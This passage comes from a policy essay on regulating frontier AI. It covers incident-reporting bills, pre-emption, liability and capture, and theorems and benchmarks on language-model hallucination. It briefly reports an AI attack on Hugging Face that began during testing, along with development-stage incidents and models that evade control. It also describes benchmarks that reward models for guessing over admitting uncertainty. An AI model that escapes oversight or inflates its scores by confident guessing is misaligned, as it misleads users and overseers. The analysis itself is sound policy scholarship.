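Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered it. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing, and the attack began in a test. It also applies to systems that a company offers to others, while the attack involved an unreleased model. SB 53 and Newsom's advisers both address internal use, but only the advisers would add a power to intervene.

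### Whether states can go further

A federal law can override state law, which is called pre-emption. Federal rules can set a ceiling, so that states can't require more than Congress does, or a floor, so that states can require more but not less. For example, if a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and a state required reports within three days, the state's deadline would be invalid under a ceiling but valid under a floor.

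Congress has moved towards a federal minimum that states can exceed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The draft that led to the FRONTIER Act contained a shorter ban, of three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June 2026). The Act would bar states from creating "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would override state laws only where they protect people less than the federal law does.

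Even if federal law sets only a minimum standard, people could disagree about whether a state law meets it. For example, a state might require audits twice as often as the federal law but let a company's own staff carry them out. Somebody would have to decide whether the state's rule was more protective or less, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

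The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act. Colorado had already replaced that law in May, before any court had ruled on it. Campaigners objected that the new version dropped important testing requirements.

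None of these federal bills was law at the start of December. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities would be enough to pass a bill in the House but not to override a veto from Trump. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

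### A model that gives bad medical advice

Suppose a company earns several billion dollars a year from a general chatbot that it trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Millions of people ask the chatbot about their health, and it is often wrong about which medicines are safe to take together. Over a year, 60 people are seriously injured after following its advice. The model can't help anyone build a weapon and has never escaped its developer's control.

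SB 53 requires a developer it covers to publish a framework and a report on its model. The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, so patients may learn that the developer advises against relying on the model for medical decisions. The law does not require the developer to measure how often the model's medical advice is wrong.

The 60 injuries don't count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even though they exceed its threshold of 50. The law counts harm from a single incident, and these injuries came from many. The harm must also come from a model that gives expert-level help with certain weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Bad advice isn't one of these causes, so a single error that injured a thousand people wouldn't count either.

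The company wouldn't have to report the injuries as a critical safety incident either. The nearest category is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The law doesn't define loss of control, but the term would have to be read very broadly to cover a wrong answer.

Anthropic's draft would not allow a block, because the danger does not come from any of the three causes the draft lists. An outside evaluator could find the problem during a regular review and still have no imminent danger of the listed kind to report.

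The AI Kill Switch Act might apply to a chatbot that wrongly tells patients they can combine two drugs. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government could step in once unintended conduct by an AI system had killed at least ten people or done $100 million of damage to the economy. If ten patients died, Homeland Security would have to decide whether a wrong answer counts as unintended conduct. Somebody would also have to trace the deaths to the chatbot, which could be hard because a doctor treating a bad reaction may never find out where the patient got the idea to combine the drugs.

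The bill's remedy is suitable because an order would have to be proportionate, so the department could make the company disable medical answers and leave the rest of the chatbot running. But the department could issue an order only after the deaths or the damage had occurred, and not on the basis of an error rate that a tester had measured before release.

The EU's rules offer a better chance of earlier action. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health that can spread on a large scale. The company could object that the definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that getting drug interactions wrong is not one of them. The Commission would have to win that argument before using its powers over systemic risk.

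Older laws apply to some versions of the case. Patients can sue, and if the company had hired a verifier under SB 813, the audit could help either side in court. The US Food and Drug Administration can regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, but a company can often avoid this by offering a chatbot for general use. The FRONTIER Act would leave in place general law and state rules for businesses that deploy AI, so a state could still set standards for a hospital that used the model.

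Jayapal's framework could cover the chatbot before release if the government classed it as high-risk. The standards that Newsom's advisers want could also cover it before release if California chose to include medical accuracy. Gary Marcus's proposed review would cover it simply because so many people use it. SB 53 would not apply to a less accurate chatbot trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations, even if it had as many users.

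## The case against stricter external regulation

The patients in that example could sue the chatbot's developer, and some opponents of new rules think lawsuits are all the oversight AI needs. Others fear that the biggest AI companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, or that the rules would help China. Still others want rules for the businesses that use AI, not for its developers, or doubt that the government could regulate AI well. Some of these objections apply to any outside check, and others only to a particular design, such as a licence or an auditor paid by the developer.

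### Whether lawsuits are enough

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Josh Hawley complained that regulators usually end up under the control of the industries they oversee. He suggested a simpler approach to the witnesses, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Congress, he proposed, could create a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI and allow class actions. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, reprints the exchange because the investors Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the technology company Palantir, and David Sacks, a leading adviser to Donald Trump on AI, had just revived the argument. Sacks told the AI companies to stop pretending they needed an approval process "that supersedes product liability", according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*.

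Lawsuits have the advantage of dealing with harm that has already happened, so nobody has to predict which of a model's abilities will prove dangerous. The threat of a lawsuit can also change a company's behaviour before anyone gets hurt. In *The Real AI Fear*, the columnist Andy Kessler (2026) gives the example of BMW and Mercedes, which won approval in Germany in 2024 for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road. Both companies paused the feature in 2026, citing costs, but Kessler is convinced that they feared liability, because a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash in such a car. If he is right, the prospect of lawsuits held back a risky product. But the carmakers had also needed official approval, so in this case liability worked alongside regulation.

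The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works better than regulation when companies understand the risks better than a regulator would, but worse when companies couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause or when victims often wouldn't sue. AI fits both descriptions because developers know more about their models than any agency does, while some of the possible harms are very large and others are hard to trace.

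Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. If the developer has only $100 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $100 million a year, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, although the public would benefit if it spent up to $1 billion. Harm that is hard to trace has a similar effect. If only one in ten patients discovers that a chatbot's advice caused their injury, the developer pays for about a tenth of the harm.

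In 2023 Marcus replied to Hawley that litigation could take a decade or more and that the law had gaps. Nobody knew, for example, whether chatbots came under Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Hawley asked whether courts were really slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways they were. Congress still hasn't passed a law for frontier models, which supports Hawley's doubt.

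The history of social media supports both men's arguments. The law professor Ellen Goodman said in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that the United States went three decades without a regulatory framework for social media, which left regulation to the courts. Meta recently agreed to pay state attorneys general $17 billion. Lawsuits can therefore make a technology company pay a great deal, but the payment may come many years after the harm began.

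Judges also lack the technical knowledge to apply liability to AI consistently, according to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI disagrees with him and calls liability the most suitable tool for many of the problems, partly because federal regulation has limits of its own.

Marcus also wants companies to be liable, but he doesn't see why liability should rule out regulation, since aviation has both. Liability and regulation can help each other. Audits and incident reports give courts evidence, and written standards help them decide whether a developer was careless. Hawley now supports both. His original question would be an argument against all advance oversight only if courts could deal with every kind of harm, including permanent or untraceable harm.

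### Capture and the protection of incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of its regulators. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

AI seems especially open to regulatory capture because lawmakers know so little about it. Lawmakers ask the leading companies for help, and those companies suggest rules they can easily meet. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes the result as "guardrails that double as moats". An audit, for example, costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. An annual audit costing $5 million would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in $5 billion a year, but half at a start-up that brings in $10 million.

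This objection has supporters across the political spectrum. Sacks accused the companies of wanting to suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel". Lonsdale said he didn't want an "oligopoly" to control policy, according to CNA's *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*, though he owns a small stake in Anthropic. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, published a paper that warned of capture and "regulatory moats". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the paper also criticised industry proposals for concentrating on catastrophic risk, which may leave out harms to civil rights. That focus may also leave out harms from bad medical advice.

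The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* argues more bluntly that AI companies welcome regulation only if they have designed it. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal testing body, be the main regulator. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and nearly every AI company belongs to the institute's consortium on AI standards.

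Even if start-ups are exempt from regulation, a shortage of assessors could hold back AI companies that are growing fast enough to challenge the leaders. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire licensed assessors for continuing reviews, according to the newsletter amuse, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The newsletter criticizes the bill but accepts that "a garage lab" would not face a licensing board on its first day. It is more concerned about a shortage of assessors. If only three firms were qualified to inspect bridges and every appointment took nine months, the delay could stop a builder as effectively as a ban. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on the market for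 auditors, which would reveal a shortage but not end it.

Capture can also make rules too weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define it as industry turning regulation towards private interests at the public's expense, so a law that demands too little can result from capture just as much as one that keeps out competitors. Anthropic's draft bill is an example of weak rules because it sets a high bar for blocking a model. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), the bill would also let companies pay their own evaluators. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. Fear of capture is therefore a poor reason to prefer self-regulation, under which the companies already have all the control.

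It matters who pays AI inspectors. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded mostly by industry and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers and also covers investment bankers. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read all of FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013. He found that it had punished only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger. FINRA is itself supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and an AI version without such a supervisor would probably be weaker.

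Competition between inspectors can make them more lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess packages of loans. If one agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient one, as Keller Scholl recalls in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government had certified those agencies, just as California plans to designate AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditor laws, sees a possible conflict of interest in evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

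A regulator could remove most of that conflict by collecting a fee from developers and choosing the auditors itself, but it would still have to check for other connections between auditors and developers. Sacks claims that METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which counts against the idea that it does what Anthropic wants. A law could still make every auditor disclose its donors. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* draws a broader lesson from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, which called for binding rules on how officials deal with companies.

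### Innovation and competition with China

The Trump administration mainly objects that regulation would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. Trump also thinks the existing police and courts offer enough protection, according to Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026). Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

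Sam Altman makes a more careful argument for what he calls a lighter touch. In an interview with Politico in autumn 2026, he said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* quotes him as saying he would turn down a guarantee of no major hacks and no scams, because people will do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad with AI.

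Altman made an exception for catastrophic risks such as a serious loss of control, so his argument largely doesn't address Dario Amodei's case for regulation. It applies mainly to the everyday failures that worry Marcus, where its weakness is that the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit. The law professor whom a chatbot falsely accused, for example, gained nothing when AI improved other people's spreadsheets. OpenAI itself has recently supported tougher rules, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'*.

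Opponents of regulation seldom say how much it would cost, and frontier AI laws are too new to have produced much direct evidence. The best comparison may be the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They found that the law drove out about a third of the apps and cut the number of new ones by half.

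That harm is serious, even if many of the lost apps had few users. But the GDPR applies to tiny developers, whom the frontier AI laws mostly exempt. Anthropic's progress sped up over roughly the period when the EU's and California's rules took effect, so disclosure rules are evidently compatible with rapid progress. Progress might have been faster without them, though, and rules that delay a release would slow it more than rules that require a report.

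How much a delay hurts a company depends on how close its competitors are. Townhall puts Meta's open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. A 60-day government review would use up about half of that lead in released products. The effect on research would be smaller, because a company could work on its next model while it waited. Amodei's proposed waiting period would limit some of that work, since it also covers internal use.

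Rules for selling AI in the United States would also apply to Chinese companies selling there, so American companies would lose ground mainly in other markets and in research. The competition argument is therefore strongest against pauses, waiting periods and slow licensing. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, Anna August (2026), who audits AI systems for a living, proposes registration of frontier models, incident reports with a legal deadline, and independent audits that cover testing. August points out that none of these measures requires anyone to slow down.

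Even some advocates of free markets accept some regulation. The AEI report on state laws calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (Herbosch, 2026) rejects the idea that regulators must choose between safety and innovation.

### Regulating uses instead of models

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the best-known critics of AI hype, share Marcus's view that AI systems are unreliable but oppose licensing for developers. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. A new method has to become a product, and then organisations have to change how they work to use it. Unreliability slows this process, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so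 they expect society to have time to adapt.

One of their examples is a program from the health software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals when a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The program used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as one of its inputs, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

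Epic's program was much simpler than a language model, but it shows why Narayanan and Kapoor want checks where people use AI. The program would have looked reliable in a test at the developer's site, because it failed only when doctors needed a warning about something they didn't already know. Misuse can be just as hard to detect by examining the model alone. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a shop from a fraudster, so a spam filter may be a better defence than restricting the model.

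They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. Owners can limit that power with permissions, monitoring and a way to shut the system off. PocketOS, for example, could have used a narrower access token. They oppose licences for powerful models because licences would concentrate the technology in a few companies, and a fault at one of them could affect everyone. They would rather make society resilient through better computer security, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

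Marcus and the two Princeton researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor, therefore share a belief about unreliability but favor different policies. Marcus concludes that someone should test the developer's system before millions of people use it, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a test would reveal much. Expecting scaling to fail doesn't settle where outsiders can best catch the failures, or how much damage the failures will do before people adapt. Kapoor's later work on reliability fits his and Narayanan's approach, because the measure he helped develop applies to whole agents performing tasks. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) also recommends rules based on uses and impact, although it finds that existing regulations rest on assumptions that don't fit generative AI.

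Rules based on uses, like IBM's proposal in 2023, leave a gap for general chatbots that people consult directly. They can also miss what a system does outside its official use. August audited a university chatbot meant to answer general questions about matters such as the academic calendar, and found that it had been opening students' personal records. Since the EU doesn't class such a chatbot as high-risk, the university had no duty to report it.

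The incidents of summer 2026 are harder to address with this approach, though they did limited damage. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the incidents happened during development and testing, before the public had access to the models. A rule for hospitals or banks could not have prevented them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's principles could still cover such cases if the law treated the developer as a user of its own agents. The law could then limit an agent's internet access during tests, and require monitoring and a way to stop the agent, without deciding who may build a model. The objection to regulating models is therefore much stronger against licences than against rules on how developers run their systems.

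### Whether the government can do the job

Even a well-designed law needs competent people to enforce it. Nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). Frazier calls the result a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to computing power can do the research needed to hold the companies to account. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) depends on voluntary agreements with the developers whose models it tests.

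The shortage of computing power is easier to solve than the shortage of skilled staff. Drug companies run and pay for their own clinical trials, but under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration. An AI regulator could similarly make developers provide computing power for tests that it chose. Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency, but creating one would take time, and it would have to compete with the companies' salaries to hire staff. Until then, the government could rely on outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

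Political independence is a harder problem, because a government that can block a dangerous model might also block one from a company it dislikes. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. When the company wouldn't give up those limits, the department labelled Claude a supply-chain risk. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk discusses the case with Ball, who drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser. Mounk calls the step extraordinary because officials usually reserve that label for companies such as Huawei, which he describes as effectively controlled by the Chinese state.

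The government did that without a frontier AI law, and it also used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's models in June. In *AI #175*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that officials had shown they could have a model taken down on 90 minutes' notice because of a misunderstanding. Rejecting new legislation would leave these powers in place. A law could restrict them by requiring officials to publish a reason, meet a stated standard of evidence and defend the decision in court.

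Stricter regulation could also give the government new powers, and the risk of abuse depends on what happens when officials do nothing. Under a licensing system, a hostile administration could stop a company by leaving its application unanswered. If developers can release a model unless the government objects, officials have to act openly and a judge can review their reasons. That arrangement protects companies better but has the same weakness as Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, under which a model can be released if the government misses its deadline.

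## Whether theory sets a floor on errors

A mathematical proof could settle, without experiments, whether bigger models will keep failing as Marcus predicts. People cite several published theorems as such a proof, but the theorems define errors differently and make different assumptions about the model, so they don't all show the same thing.

### A proof that every model is wrong somewhere

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give the most general result in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates in this world if, however long it trains, it gets at least one question wrong. They assume only that the model is computable, meaning that a computer program could produce its answers, and that it always gives an answer eventually. The result holds for any network design, training method or amount of data.

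The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues list every model at every stage of its training, then choose the correct answers so that each entry gets at least one wrong. Here is the construction for three models whose answers are numbers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 2 |
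| Model 2 | 4 | **9** | 2 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **2** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 10 | 3 |

Each correct answer is one more than the number in bold above it, so Model 1 is wrong on question 1, Model 2 on question 2, and so on for ever. A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. If the correct answer to question 1 has to differ from Model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 from the answers of Models 1 and 2, and so on, then Model 100 is wrong on question 100 and every question after it.

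The construction works because the correct answers depend on what the models answer, whereas the safe dose of a drug does not. The theorem shows that no single method can master every conceivable set of correct answers, but it doesn't identify a real question that a model must get wrong or establish how often a model will be wrong. A computer can calculate the correct answers to the questions in the construction, so some program outside the list gets all of them right. The definition of hallucination is also very broad, because it includes "I don't know" unless that is the correct answer.

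*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a review, takes the theorem to mean that models can't eliminate their own hallucinations and need external aids, such as document search and human checks. Those aids may well help, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. A model combined with a search program and a fixed database is also a computable system, so the theorem applies to it too, as it does to the neurosymbolic systems Marcus prefers and any other program a person could write. A tool avoids this limit only if it brings in correct answers from outside the system, as when somebody takes a measurement.

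### Infinitely many errors that users almost never meet

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version. They object to the practical conclusions people draw from it, because a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely be wrong in use.

Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and each later question half as often as the one before. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly gets infinitely many wrong, but the chance that a user asks one of those is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

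Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as desired, whatever the correct answers are and whichever questions people tend to ask. Their proof needed only one training method that works, and they chose a very crude one called Rote Memorizer. It stores the answers to all training questions below a certain length and returns a blank for everything else. There are finitely many short questions, so a large enough training set will include nearly all the ones people ask. Very long questions are rare enough to ignore.

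This can take far more data than language models are trained on. There are about 4 × 10^28 possible 20-character strings of letters and spaces, whereas Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 × 10^12 tokens. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend the method, but they show that in the worst case no other method could work with much less data unless it relied on some regularity in language. The training answers must also be correct, and the training questions must resemble the ones users will ask.

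Their result therefore leaves open whether people could collect a dataset that would make a chatbot reliable, but it shows that Xu and colleagues' theorem can't explain why today's chatbots fail. When a model invents a court case, the cause is its data or its algorithm, and developers can work on both.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive an error rate for base models, which have been through pre-training but no later training. They assume that the training text contains no mistakes, since mistakes in the text would only add to the model's own.

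They start from the idea that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Imagine an exam in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the model has to sort them. Any language model can take this exam because it gives every statement a probability, and an examiner can count a statement as accepted if its probability is above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

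error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the exam − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses to a question and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that passes the threshold and the share of the training text that does. If δ is zero and a model sorts 10% of the exam wrongly, more than 19% of what it generates will be errors.

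Pre-training pushes δ towards zero. If δ is not zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted statements together would reduce the loss, and training keeps making changes that reduce the loss.

How well a model can do on the exam depends on the subject. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model can know a birthday only if it was in the training data. To estimate how many birthdays are missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, 20 of species she has seen only once. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that her next sighting will be of a new species.

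If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of later birthday questions will be about people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. A calibrated base model gives dates about as readily as its training text does, and a random guess is right once in 365 times, so the model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

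The exact theorem subtracts a correction for chance, which shrinks as the training set grows. With perfect calibration, the floor is about 18% for 100 million birthday statements and under 8% for one million, so the 20% figure is a good approximation only for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the share of facts seen once, so nobody could prove a much higher floor from the same assumptions.

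This result is the best theoretical support for Marcus's third premise. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a larger network trained on the same text has the same floor. More text reduces errors on the facts it repeats, but it also adds new facts that appear only once.

But the result covers only arbitrary facts. Large models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training data. Other errors have causes that developers can remove. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through intermediate steps, spelled out the word and found the one D, so more computing power at the time of answering helped here.

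In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, the model became less calibrated, and in some cases it hallucinated half as often.

An earlier version of the theorem, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defined truth oddly. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it made a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors, without specifying how to tell them apart.

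### Why a model can avoid hallucinating

Kalai and colleagues nevertheless argue that hallucination is inevitable only in base models. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". This is consistent with their inequality because the system is badly calibrated. It says "I don't know" far more often than ordinary text does, which makes δ large and removes the floor on errors. Later training can move a language model in the same direction.

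*Why language models hallucinate*, a summary by OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. A system that declines every question never hallucinates, but it also fails to help. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) studies the harder problem of avoiding false answers while still guaranteeing answers to a large range of questions.

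Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist through later training mainly because of how developers test models. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Guessing on these tests can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that guesses gets 10 more right and 30 wrong on average, so it scores about 70. The model that admits it doesn't know scores 60 and looks worse, although it has given no false answers.

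The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the cost is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

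p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

The average score for answering is zero when p is 75%. A model that is 60% confident loses 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% confident gains 0.6. Saying "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 75% confident. Under this rule, the guesser in the example scores 70 − 90, or −20, and the more honest model still scores 60.

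*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested the rule on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. It also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers differ. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score.

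Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question, even though the instructions stated the penalty. A model can follow the rule only if it can estimate how likely it is to be right, and these models were badly overconfident. The experiment changed the questions but not the training, so it doesn't show that developers who adopted the new marking would get models that decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong.

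### Uncertainty that the question leaves open

Even a model that knew every fact could not answer a question that left out something essential. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, turns this into a limit on any model's performance, which he calls the reliability ceiling:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output, Y, before anyone has seen the input, X. I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. Suppose the right dose of a medicine could be any of eight, all equally likely. Picking one out of eight takes three yes-or-no questions, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. If the patient's description of her illness narrows the choice to two, 1 bit remains. The input has removed 2 of the 3 bits, so the ceiling is about 0.67.

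The ceiling isn't a success rate. A model that has to pick one of the two remaining doses will be right 50% of the time, not 67%. So R* doesn't directly give a permitted error rate, and it isn't directly comparable to a doctor's record.

The proof relies on a standard rule of information theory, that processing a message can't add information about something the message doesn't contain. Majumdar's contribution is to divide the gap below 1 into two parts. More context can close the resolvable part. If the choice between the two doses depends on the patient's weight, the system can ask for it or look it up in her records, and the ceiling rises to 1. No context can close the subjective part, because it comes from disagreement between people, for example about what counts as a good poem. Majumdar puts medical diagnosis among the tasks that could in principle reach 1, and open-ended advice among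 those that can't.

Majumdar equates the constant term in the Chinchilla law with the uncertainty that remains after the model has seen the input. Some of this uncertainty is harmless, because many programs can pass the same tests and a model needs to write only one.

Mistakes can also build up over a long output. Majumdar proves that the chance of an acceptable result falls as the output gets longer, but he assumes that later text never repairs an earlier mistake. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line doesn't fit that assumption. He also shows that an outside checker that corrects the text along the way can slow the decline. He expects this to work well for code, where a checker can find many mistakes close to where they occur, and badly for poetry, where a line's quality may depend on lines not yet written.

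The evidence for Majumdar's theory is still thin. He compared the best scores on groups of benchmarks and found that mathematics scores had levelled off near the maximum, while most writing scores had levelled off well below it. His theory predicts this pattern, but scores can also level off because the marking is poor or because current models share a weakness. He also measured how strongly words in different positions depend on each other in five datasets, but he used a simplified measure and passages of only 32 tokens. He acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly and that estimating it reliably is still an open problem.

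Majumdar thinks both sides are partly right about whether language models are "hitting a wall", because scaling works but reaches different ceilings on different tasks. If so, a critic who expects a permanent limit on a particular task has to show that the missing information is subjective and that the system couldn't ask for it.

### Comparison with a competent professional

None of these results sets a floor above the error rate of a competent professional. Xu and colleagues give no error rate. Majumdar's ceiling applies to anyone who has only the model's input, so a doctor reading the same message couldn't exceed it either. A doctor may do better in practice because she can examine the patient, but some of the information she gains could also be given to the model.

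Kalai and colleagues' 20% floor on errors applies when a model has to recall birthdays from its training. A professional would also know very few strangers' birthdays from memory, so she would look them up or admit that she didn't know. Search lets a model look them up too. Once the right date is in the text in front of the model, it no longer has to have learned the date in training, and the floor doesn't apply.

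When a patient asks whether two medicines are safe together, the pharmacists' database supplies a fact that a base model may have seen once or never. The database can't show that the patient is also taking a third medicine, but the system can ask, as a pharmacist would. If the database doesn't list the pair, the system should say so. Kalai and colleagues warn that a model with search may still guess when the search finds no answer if its developer trained it for tests that reward guessing.

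Checking has limits too. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. A program that compared the answers would have caught these guesses, but not a mistake the model had learned from its training text and repeated every time, such as a popular myth about which medicines are safe to combine. Catching that requires a source that doesn't share the mistake, and no theorem here limits how often such a source could be right.

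## Whether measured reliability improves with scale

Theory doesn't settle whether scaling will make AI systems reliable, so researchers have to measure it. This is difficult because companies rarely publish the size of their best models. Researchers can compare open models of known size, but these are weaker than the best models. They can also compare successive releases of commercial models, but size, data and training methods all change together between releases.

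### Wrong answers in place of evasive ones

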